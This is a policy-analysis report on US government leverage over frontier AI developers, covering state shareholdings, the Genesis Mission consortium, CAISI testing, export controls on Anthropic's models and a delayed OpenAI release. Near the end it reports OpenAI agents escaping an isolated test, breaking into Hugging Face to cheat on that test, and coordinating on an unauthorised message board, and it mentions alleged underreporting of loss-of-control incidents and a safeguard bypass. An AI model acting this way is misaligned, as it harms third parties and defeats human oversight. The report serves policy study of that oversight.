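Even without owning shares, the government has a financial interest in AI companies because it taxes their profits. If OpenAI's $852 billion valuation reflects future profits after the 21% federal corporate tax, those profits would be worth about $1,078 billion before tax, and the tax on them about $226 billion. The same safety order would then cost the government roughly $22.6 billion in future tax, over five times its loss on the shares. This is a generous estimate, since companies often pay less than the full rate and OpenAI's rivals might earn, and pay tax on, some of the profits it lost.

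The conflict-of-interest argument is therefore weaker than it sounds if officials think mainly about the Treasury's long-term income. It is stronger if they worry about political embarrassment. When a regulator delays a model, nobody reports the lost future tax, but journalists can work out the same afternoon how much a public shareholding has fallen in value. That would embarrass a president who had taken credit for the investment, much as refusing a permit for the Detroit reactor would have embarrassed AEC chairman Lewis Strauss.

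The evidence from public ownership elsewhere is modest. Konisky and Teodoro found mixed signs of leniency, and their evidence came from wholly publicly owned bodies. The Intel stake has not tested the argument either, because no reported regulatory decision would have seriously hurt Intel's share price.

### Can better design remove the conflict?

The government could hold non-voting shares, which would address the concern that officials might use their position to influence a model's answers. But this would also remove a possible tool of oversight, and the conflict of interest would remain because the government would still lose money when the company did. Intel's agreement comes close to this arrangement.

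An independent fund would help more, since the officials deciding on a model would not manage the shares. Commerce already holds the Intel shares and contains CAISI, which tests frontier models, so a fund under Lutnick would have put the owner and the tester under the same secretary. Bessent's plan would have spread the shares among children's accounts. The U.S. Treasury has since created a way for donors to give those accounts shares in listed companies, which could allow a similar transfer without a government shareholding.

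Even a well-insulated fund would give voters a reason to dislike strict safety rules. Sanders's office expects the $7 trillion fund to pay out 5% of its value each year, or $350 billion, a little over $1,000 per person. If new safety rules cut the fund's value by 10%, everyone's payment would fall by about $100. The office says that companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. That is true in one sense, because the public would have paid nothing for the shares, but people would still notice a smaller payment. Sanders's commission would also have to promote both public safety and the fund's financial solvency, which is another mixed mandate.

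Equal stakes in every developer would reduce the government's temptation to favour one of them. If it held 5% of each of four companies worth $852 billion apiece, an order that cut one company's value by 10% would cost it $4.26 billion, or $2.13 billion if half of the lost value went to the other three. A safety rule that cut the value of all four by 10% would cost it about $17 billion. Spreading the stakes would therefore reduce the government's loss from stopping one dangerous model but increase its loss from regulating the whole industry. Equal stakes would also require either the agreement of companies that have so far shown no interest or a law forcing them to take part.

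The best argument for public ownership is that it could give the government powers that American regulators lack. A shareholder with the right contract can demand information, attend board meetings and veto decisions. A golden share in a company that develops frontier models could let the government see safety tests and block a release, and the share would remain in force if the company's management changed.

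An ordinary 5% stake would give the government very little power over a company, because it could not block anything by itself and founders often keep control through special shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's October prospectus that its founders will largely run it indefinitely through a special class of share. The 50% stake Sanders proposes, however, could block most decisions. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, which opposes the bill, argues that putting the government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives.

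A veto also doesn't have to come with a financial interest. In return for land or electricity, the government could ask for a golden share that carries a veto but pays no dividend and cannot be sold, so it would lose no money on the share by using the veto. A licensing law would give it the same power over every developer, including those that wanted nothing from the government, just as the FDA can refuse to approve a Pfizer vaccine without owning part of the company.

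### What a stake signals to investors

Official ownership can also change how others treat a company. Shapiro told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. By June 2026 Intel's shares were worth nearly seven times the price in the government's deal, but the company was also recovering and demand for chips was strong, so it is hard to say how much the government's support contributed. The shares then fell about 60% from their June peak while the government still held its stake, so investors evidently did not think the stake guaranteed a minimum price.

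A government stake might reassure lenders in particular, because they care more about whether a company will repay them than about its growth, and a government that owns part of a company may prefer to rescue it. NOTUS reported the worry that a stake could increase the incentive for a bailout, and Fortune (2026) described a holding in loss-making AI companies as a bailout in disguise. Fortune's description goes too far, because a company that gives away its shares receives no money for them. But the expectation of a future rescue could still lower a company's borrowing costs. If a developer owed $100 billion and its lenders accepted half a percentage point less interest, it would save $500 million a year.

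Expecting a government rescue would weaken safety enforcement even if no official ever protected the company. A regulator's threat to stop a product works partly because the company could fail without the revenue, and a company that expects a rescue has less to fear. Smaller rivals without a public shareholder would pay more to borrow.

Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may want insurance against regulation as well as against Chinese competition and weak profits. The timing of OpenAI's offer fits that explanation, since the offer became public days after officials had asked the company to limit a model's release. But Altman had been suggesting the same thing for more than a year. According to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), a government stake would suit Trump's existing preference for light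 regulation, in which case the shares might do little to change policy.

A stake could also harm the company. Intel earned 76% of its revenue abroad in 2024 and warned that having the US government as a large shareholder might expose it to foreign subsidy rules and other restrictions. Foreign governments might be reluctant to run public services on an AI model from a company that Washington partly owned.

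Companies outside such an arrangement have a different worry. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that its views on AI safety might expose it to political backlash or "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Prospectuses list many risks that never happen, but if the government owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, it would be much harder to convince people that an order against Anthropic was only about safety.

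## November 2025 to November 2026: the Genesis Mission Consortium

While officials talked about taking shares in AI developers, the Energy Department was bringing the same companies into its national laboratories. The Genesis Mission is the department's programme to speed up science with AI. Its consortium is the clearest American example of a state-backed compute consortium, although the companies supply computing to the government, which reverses the usual arrangement.

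President Trump launched the mission on November 24, 2025. The founding order, the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares it to the Manhattan Project and directs the energy secretary to build an "American Science and Security Platform". The platform will combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, commercial cloud computing, federal scientific data, AI models trained on that data, and AI agents that help plan and run experiments. The aim is to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

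Officials named 26 scientific challenges in February 2026, and FedScoop reported that the list later grew to 33. One of the new challenges is to design weapons components faster with AI agents. Zhang's *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025) reports that the first $320 million went largely to national laboratories. By July 2026, more than 15 agencies were contributing to the mission, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

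### Who runs it

The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, leads the mission as a whole, and the energy secretary carries it out. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) names Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, as the mission's director.

In December 2025 the Department of Energy signed collaboration agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, xAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). The consortium followed in February 2026. RTI International, an independent research institute, administers it through TechWerx, a hub it manages for the department. RTI International's *Accelerating AI-Enabled Discovery to Deliver Real-World Impact* describes the job as running daily operations, arranging partnerships, agreements and subawards, and organising working groups. According to MeriTalk,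 the department also expects the consortium to promote funding calls and track how well projects do. The administrator therefore has to both attract participants and report on whether their work succeeds.

The consortium has four working groups, on AI models, data, computing and robotics. RTI International names Adam Klich as consortium lead, but its accounts do not mention a board or set out the membership agreement, so it is unclear from them who can impose conditions on members or expel one. According to Everglade's *The Genesis Mission*, members contribute computing, AI tokens, expertise or other support. In return, they get access to shared computing, data and facilities through separate project agreements with the department, its laboratories and each other.

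RTI is in a similar position to the company that managed the vaccine consortium in 2020. The department signs its main research awards directly, so it should hold those contracts itself. If RTI signs subawards in its own name, they might be as hard for the public to get as the Novavax contract.

The founding order requires the energy secretary to send the president an annual report on the platform, the research and the partnerships. The secretary has no duty to publish the report or give it to Congress. Congress can still call officials to testify, and both Gil and Kratsios have testified.

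### What funded teams sign

The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) contains the most detailed public terms. It is the template for a $293 million round of research awards and does not govern consortium membership or donated credits. The awards are "other transaction" agreements, like many of the vaccine contracts.

Ownership of the results depends on the award. Each award uses either a standard patent clause or a simplified one, and either open or proprietary terms for data. The team members divide the remaining rights among themselves in a project agreement. They must show it to the department, but they may black out sensitive business terms that officials don't need for checking compliance. A team can mark much of the data it delivers as protected, but not its summary reports or general test results.

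The audit terms are stronger. GAO and the department's inspector general can examine any records relevant to the research, and officials can visit the site. Teams must disclose conflicts of interest, and their confidentiality agreements cannot override employees' existing rights to report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". However, the department may use outside personnel to oversee the agreements if they sign conflict-of-interest and secrecy forms.

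Under the milestone version of the contract, the department pays teams only after it has accepted each piece of work. It can end an agreement over a missed milestone or a serious breach, and either side can leave on thirty days' notice without giving a reason. The department can also take back a payment if it finds a serious foreign-influence risk that the team cannot reduce, and the team cannot appeal its decision about the risk.

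### The October pledges

On October 8, 2026, the White House announced that 11 partners had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists the three largest amounts. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the figures for Anthropic and Google in *英伟达、AMD、OpenAI等巨头承诺24亿美元，特朗普政府借AI推动联邦科研* (2026).

| Partner | Pledge | Share of the total |
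|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion | 41.7% |
| AMD | $500 million | 20.8% |
| OpenAI | $200 million | 8.3% |
| Anthropic | $150 million | 6.3% |
| Google | $150 million | 6.3% |
| The other six together | $400 million | 16.7% |

The two chipmakers, Nvidia and AMD, account for 62.5% of the total. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three frontier developers in the table, together pledged only as much as AMD. Nvidia's contribution covers five years (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*), so it averages $200 million a year.

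Neither Wilkinson nor 凤凰网 explains how the partners valued their credits. A company could use its list price, the discounted price a large customer would pay, or its own cost. If, for example, OpenAI valued its $200 million gift at list price and spent 40 cents to supply each dollar of credit, the gift would cost it $80 million.

The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) requires recipients of its research awards to value contributions using their usual accounting policies and to claim no more than fair market value. If the October partners did something similar, the $2.4 billion is an estimate of what the credits would sell for, and the companies will spend less than that.

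How useful the credits are to scientists depends on whether they can use them when they need to. Cloud computing is scarce and expensive, and 凤凰网 noted that it was unclear how the companies would reserve capacity for researchers. Without priority access, researchers may not get much use from their credits in months when demand is high.

It is also unclear how much of the money is new. The consortium had already announced more than $800 million in commitments from 40 organisations in July. ExecutiveGov separately reported $40 million in tokens and cloud credits from Google's public-sector business. The October total may include these sums, so adding the figures together could count some gifts twice.

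### Who depends on whom

A threat to expel Nvidia from the consortium would be weak, because expulsion would save the company $200 million a year in donations. The COVID-19 computing consortium had the same weakness.

In return, members can work with federal data and laboratories, and scientists who learn to use their products may later become paying customers. ExecutiveGov quoted one executive, Sengupta, who expected that after the initial investment "the revenue will flow", although he also said the arrangement was less about money than about building something together. Some donors are also recipients. According to GovConWire, IBM will provide up to $50 million in access to quantum computers over five years and will lead one of the funded projects. Gil's years at IBM are the kind of social tie that Kwak described, though they are not evidence of favouritism.

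The earlier formula shows how little leverage this gives the government. Suppose again that OpenAI's credits cost it $80 million, and that it expects $120 million in benefits from taking part. Expulsion would cost it the difference:

*S* = $120 million − $80 million = $40 million.

If OpenAI put the chance of expulsion at 0.5, it would accept a safety condition costing up to $20 million. But the government would lose credits worth up to $200 million by expelling OpenAI, so 0.5 is probably far too high. OpenAI could also threaten to take its credits elsewhere.

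The laboratories still have their own supercomputers, and officials could replace one developer's credits with another's. The government also has no loan or shareholding to protect. Losing Nvidia would be much harder than losing one developer, because many of the other partners' credits are probably used on Nvidia chips too.

Laboratories could still become locked in to one company as they write their software around its agents. When the free credits run out, they would have to pay that company or rebuild their work. It is too early to say how common this will be, since the template for the first large round of awards dates only from July 2026. In August 2026 the department launched a Genesis Open Models Initiative, which would reduce the risk if it produces good models that laboratories can run on their own machines.

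### Do the funding rules make it worse?

The department requires its large research teams to include both a national laboratory and a company, while a university is optional. These projects last three years and should receive $6–15 million in total. Small projects last nine months, receive $500,000 to $750,000, and need partners from at least two of three groups: national laboratories, industry, and universities or non-profits. Companies were the most common type of participant in the first 278 awards, according to Wilkinson, even though small teams did not have to include one.

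These rules increase dependence on industry in general more than on AI developers. The industry partner can be a chemical manufacturer or a small start-up, and it does not have to belong to the consortium. A company can take part without funding if it contributes ideas.

The rules also limit what companies receive. The Department of Energy expects them to get at most about 20% of a project's funding, and they must normally pay at least 20% of the cost of their own part of the research. The whole round is worth $293.76 million, so companies would get at most

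0.20 × $293.76 million ≈ $59 million,

or about a fortieth of what the October partners pledged. Even on a $15 million project, all the companies together would receive about $3 million over three years. Withholding that might worry a start-up, but it would hardly matter to OpenAI.

The cost-sharing rules favour companies with spare computing, because a company can pay its share in services instead of cash. A cloud provider could contribute credits valued at up to their market price. In April the department also added the availability of computing to the factors it considers when choosing projects. This may help teams that include a cloud company, but it could equally help teams that already have time on a laboratory's machine.

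### The budget and Gil's account

Gil's ambitions for the mission go beyond donated credits. In June 2026 he called for a new generation of AI supercomputers to work alongside the department's existing machines, in what he described as "an internet of science" (Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026)). He listed frontier models built for science among the measures of success. More publicly owned machines would make the laboratories less dependent on donors, though they would still depend on chip suppliers.

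In a December 2 Nvidia blog post, Gil said the mission had received the largest response in the department's history. EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* puts the number of proposals at more than 5,000. If all of them competed for the first 278 awards, fewer than 6% succeeded.

Some of that interest may reflect a shortage of other money. On the day the White House promoted its $5 billion, Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that Kratsios had told lawmakers in July that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. Critics have also accused Gil's office of diverting research funds to the mission. Gil rejected the accusation in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

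The dispute matters for oversight even if Gil is right. When ordinary grants shrink, scientists have more reason to join projects that need an industry partner, and officials have more reason to please the companies that donate computing. That would make it harder for a department to impose safety rules those companies oppose.

### Security rules and AI safety rules

The mission has strong rules against theft and foreign influence. The founding order calls for strict cybersecurity standards, careful vetting of users, and compliance with classification and export controls. The sample contract excludes teams controlled by China, Russia, North Korea, Iran or Belarus, and requires participating teams to report most changes in their foreign connections within fifteen business days.

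The order has much less on what the models themselves might do. It does not require testing models for dangerous abilities or reporting AI incidents, and it does not mention CAISI, though CAISI and the Energy Department could still cooperate later. One working group covers "AI model development and validation", but validation in science usually means checking that a model's predictions are correct. A model that predicts a toxin's behaviour very accurately could be more dangerous because of that accuracy.

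Safety deserves more attention here because the sample contract lists the development of "self-improving AI models" among the programme's purposes. An optional passage, in square brackets, would help. It would require a team's model to "demonstrate capabilities for interpretability, control, and robustness against adversarial attacks" and to include protection against misuse. Interpretability means that people can understand how a model reaches its answers. If officials keep the passage, the team must meet it before the department pays for the model, which makes it enforceable. But officials can leave it out, and the template sets no test for the model to pass.

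The rules on reporting incidents have a similar gap. Teams must report deaths, serious injuries, environmental violations, failures of hazard controls, damage to government equipment above $50,000, and anything likely to attract a lot of media attention. These categories would probably cover a laboratory accident caused by an AI agent, but they might not cover an agent copying itself to an unauthorised computer, unless that disrupted the project or was expected to attract media attention. The department could fix this by adding one line to the list.

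A national laboratory can order a team to stop its work there if the team breaks safety or security rules. This power covers only the team's activities with that laboratory, so it would not prevent a company from releasing a model to the public.

### What the government gains

The consortium should give the government more people who understand frontier models. The Energy Department's scientists know a great deal about nuclear weapons, materials and biology, and few regulators could hire a comparable staff. As these scientists work with AI agents every day, they may notice abilities that they would miss in a short test.

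How much this experience helps oversight depends on what the scientists can see. Credits normally give them only a customer's access, which Mehta would value much less than access to a model's internals. Scientists also need to be able to report anything worrying to someone who can act on it. Otherwise the department may get better at using models without getting better at overseeing them. It was in a similarly awkward position when it both ran the nuclear weapons plants and checked their safety.

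A more optimistic commentary published on Mondaq predicts that the platform's expectations about data, validation and model governance will spread quickly into private research, because companies will want to be ready to take part. This could happen with security, because the mission has detailed security rules. It is less likely with model safety while the main requirement is optional. The commentary also expects the rules to become barriers for companies that join late. Stigler's theory would suggest that this might make the rules more attractive to the companies already inside.

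The government's scientific datasets give it more bargaining power with AI companies than its research grants do. The founding order describes the federal collection as the world's largest, and companies cannot easily get the same data elsewhere. The order also directs the energy secretary to write standard agreements for sharing data and models. Those agreements could require a developer to give CAISI full access to a model before training it on federal data, and to report serious incidents afterwards.

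The department could also refuse to let its laboratories use any frontier model that CAISI had not tested. If one developer objected, scientists could use a rival's model, so the refusal would do the government fairly little harm. The developer would lose the laboratories as users but could still sell the untested model to everyone else.

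## 2026: what governments did when AI models and firms caused alarm

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models and persuaded OpenAI to delay the release of another. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers. Officials had good reason that summer to use any leverage over safety that government support for computing provided, but they relied on export controls, purchasing rules and informal requests instead. California, which had no known share in OpenAI's data centres, took the company to court over the break-in.

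### Testing by agreement

On May 5, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under the agreements, described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test the companies' models before release. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards so testers can see what the models can do. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI had updated their 2024 agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, so five leading developers had now promised access.

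CAISI still had no authority over the companies. NIST expected the agreements to encourage "voluntary product improvements", so a company could release the model despite a bad result. There is no evidence that any company signed in return for land, power or chips.

CAISI is also not very independent. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made it the industry's main contact in government as well as its tester. Axios noted that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, had reportedly lost the director's job after four days.

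### The June 2 order

President Trump planned to sign an order on frontier models on May 21 but postponed it that day, saying it might get in the way of America's lead over China. The administration had considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The May draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and the signed order allowed 30.

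The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. A developer could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, and officials could help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models the framework covered, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not bring it under the framework, and outsiders could not check what threshold the NSA had set.

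Under another clause, nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for new models, but officials keep any powers they have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

Senator Josh Hawley told Roll Call that he would go further and make reviews compulsory. His bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department run them. The department has the scientists to run them well, but it also runs the Genesis Mission, so it would be reviewing models from companies that donate computing to its own programme.

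### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two later disagreed about how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the models would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

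In February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude. In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work either. The label more typically goes to companies with suspected ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

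The Pentagon used its purchases as leverage to pressure Anthropic to remove safety restrictions the company had placed on its own product. Anthropic refused. The contract was worth about 0.02% of the company's $965 billion valuation in May, though losing defence contractors as customers may have cost it much more.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations. In late August a federal judge in California found one of them baseless and called it unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. In the majority's view, the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing some national-security tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can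 label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's product. In October the company announced a wider agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies. The agreement offered government customers a 40% discount.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards against such work, and Anthropic released it to the public on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test those safeguards beforehand. In Axios' *How Amazon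 and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that officials had known the release date and not objected.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of the safeguards. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies chips and data centres that Anthropic uses to train and run its models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Amazon told Anthropic about the flaw. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call on another subject, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about other companies' models too. At least five more companies contacted officials, according to Axios.

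It is unclear whether Amazon acted entirely on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. A purely commercial motive is less likely because Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. No account of the episode describes Amazon threatening to withhold chips or data centres.

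At about 1 p.m. on June 12, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. Anthropic argued that the flaw was narrow and left them running. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic now needed government approval before any foreign national could use either model, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. By 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone.

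Lutnick's legal power came from export controls. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called this the first known use of such powers against a specific frontier model. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed these powers for AI systems that people use over the internet.

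American customers lost access only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. A developer that checked nationality could obey the same order and keep selling a dangerous model to Americans. Export controls can keep technology from foreign adversaries, but they are a poor way to stop a model that is dangerous no matter who uses it.

On June 26 Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he lifted the remaining controls. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) describes the letter's terms. Anthropic would look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it released current and future models, and disclose any malicious use of Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. This power works like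 a clawback, except that no published rule limits when he can use it.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists further commitments, including earlier access for government testers and staff to work alongside them. The company had also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It promised the government "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research. The extra computing would help CAISI, but CAISI would then be testing Anthropic's models on capacity that Anthropic supplied. Britain's testers avoid that problem by using Isambard-AI.

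### Safety or politics?

Officials had reasons to worry about these models. Anthropic itself had described Mythos-class models as too dangerous for general release. The NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable's launch, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic had also damaged officials' trust that spring by adding about 50 organisations to the 111 that the administration had approved for access to Mythos. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China.

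Semafor, relying on unnamed sources, reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group was already using the flaw Amazon had found. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

The technical case for an emergency shutdown looks weaker. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do everything described in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic also wrote that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view, published just after the two sides had settled their dispute, but if it is accurate, the government's own testers did not think the original safeguards were poor.

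The political explanation is that the export controls were retaliation for the Pentagon dispute. David Sacks, a White House adviser, had called Anthropic "woke" and accused it of seeking regulatory capture by frightening people about AI. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the export controls, and said the administration had acted reluctantly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The August court ruling makes retaliation more plausible, but it concerned a different decision by a different department.

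The evidence best fits the explanation that officials genuinely feared hacking and issued an unusually harsh order because they already distrusted the company. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether he was seeing "lawfare" or "extreme national-security hawkery". Lutnick's letter gave no specific reasons, and officials had published no standard for deciding when a flaw justifies a shutdown. Anthropic said it supported letting the government block unsafe models if a statute set out a fair and transparent process.

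### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic negotiated. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved customers, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source explained that the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's Sam Altman also spoke to Lutnick, who wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve the model.

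OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on June 26. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company shared customers' names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI called this voluntary, but said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default".

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, after more testing by CAISI. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talking to the administration. The request may therefore have improved the model as well as delaying it.

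Officials cited no legal power over OpenAI and disagreed in public about whether they were approving models. In a post quoted by Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5". A week later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that no such permission was "required or granted". Ball called the result an informal licensing regime without consistent rules.

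OpenAI had just seen the government issue an order against Anthropic, a competitor that had refused a request. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person told Axios after the Fable shutdown. The order probably raised every developer's estimate of *p* in the earlier formula, without the government having to give anyone anything. The order may not fully explain OpenAI's behavior, because the company had reportedly been discussing the release with officials before June 12.

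### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from an isolated system and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were trying to cheat on the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, before it knew who was responsible. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, OpenAI reportedly did not know its agents had escaped until it saw that disclosure. OpenAI confirmed its role on July 21.

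METR, an independent research group, then investigated. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

The investigation was useful but limited. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and focused on events between July 7 and July 13. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR said it had noted any redactions important to its conclusions. One reader on the forum LessWrong praised the investigators but criticised OpenAI's terms, and suggested that Congress make companies submit to investigations after serious incidents,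 as airlines must after a crash.

One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version that CAISI had just tested, according to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?* (2026). The other was a more capable, unreleased model. CAISI tested Sol before its public release, mainly to learn whether OpenAI had adequate safeguards against misuse. The break-in happened during an internal test for which OpenAI had removed its standard safeguards. A government that examines models only before release can miss dangers that arise during development.

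The federal response was mild. Altman briefed lawmakers, the White House followed events, and House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI on July 31. No federal agency appears to have fined OpenAI or restricted its models over the break-in. In his June order, Trump had told the attorney general to prioritise computer crimes committed with AI. But hacking laws generally require intent, and OpenAI said no human had directed the agents.

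California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that he argued the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He also accused the company of misleading the public. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he alleged OpenAI had admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

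Other states had already sued OpenAI over different harms. Tech Policy Press reported in October that eight attorneys general had followed Florida in suing the company, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not.

### Was public computing ever the lever?

| Government action in 2026 | Legal power | What the company conceded |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, from March | Supply-chain rules for federal purchases | Nothing on the disputed uses |
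| CAISI agreements, May 5 | None | Access to models before release |
| Order on frontier models, June 2 | None over developers | Nothing required |
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12–30 | Export controls | A shutdown, a new filter, earlier access and reports of misuse |
| Delay of GPT-5.6, June 26–July 9 | None | A limited preview, more testing and "many changes" |
| California's suit, November 16 | State laws on unfair competition and public nuisance | Nothing yet |

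Nobody has reported an official threatening to withhold public support for computing in any of these cases. Officials had little to withhold, because Anthropic got its computing from private companies and the large data centres planned for federal land had not yet been built. In the Genesis Mission, the developers were giving computing to the government.

Lutnick may have had leverage over OpenAI. His department licenses chip exports to the Gulf, where OpenAI is due to help operate Stargate UAE, and Altman would have known this when the two men discussed GPT-5.6. But there is no evidence that Lutnick mentioned the licenses, and Anthropic's example is enough to explain why OpenAI cooperated.

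The shutdown does support one part of the lock-in argument. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude, so turning off Anthropic's newest models in June did relatively little damage to the government's own work. When officials relaxed the controls, they first restored Mythos 5 to the users whose work the government most needed to continue, which were federal agencies and companies that defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick might have hesitated to give Anthropic a 90-minute deadline if the national laboratories had been running hundreds of projects on Fable 5.

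The shutdown also hurt US allies. A British MP quoted by Nolan said that British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5, and French politicians took the shutdown as proof that Europe needed its own AI. If that leads European governments to build and use their own systems, the US government will have less leverage over them next time.

### Did OpenAI get favourable treatment?

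The government appears to have treated the two companies unequally. Anthropic got a compulsory order over a flaw that had caused no confirmed harm. OpenAI got a polite request to delay GPT-5.6, and later apparently faced no federal penalty after its agents broke into another company. News of OpenAI's offer to give the government a 5% stake came out between the request and the model's public release. At the G7 summit in June, Altman sat beside Trump while Amodei sat across the table. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that after the White House asked OpenAI for the delay, Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, warned against limiting access to advanced models.

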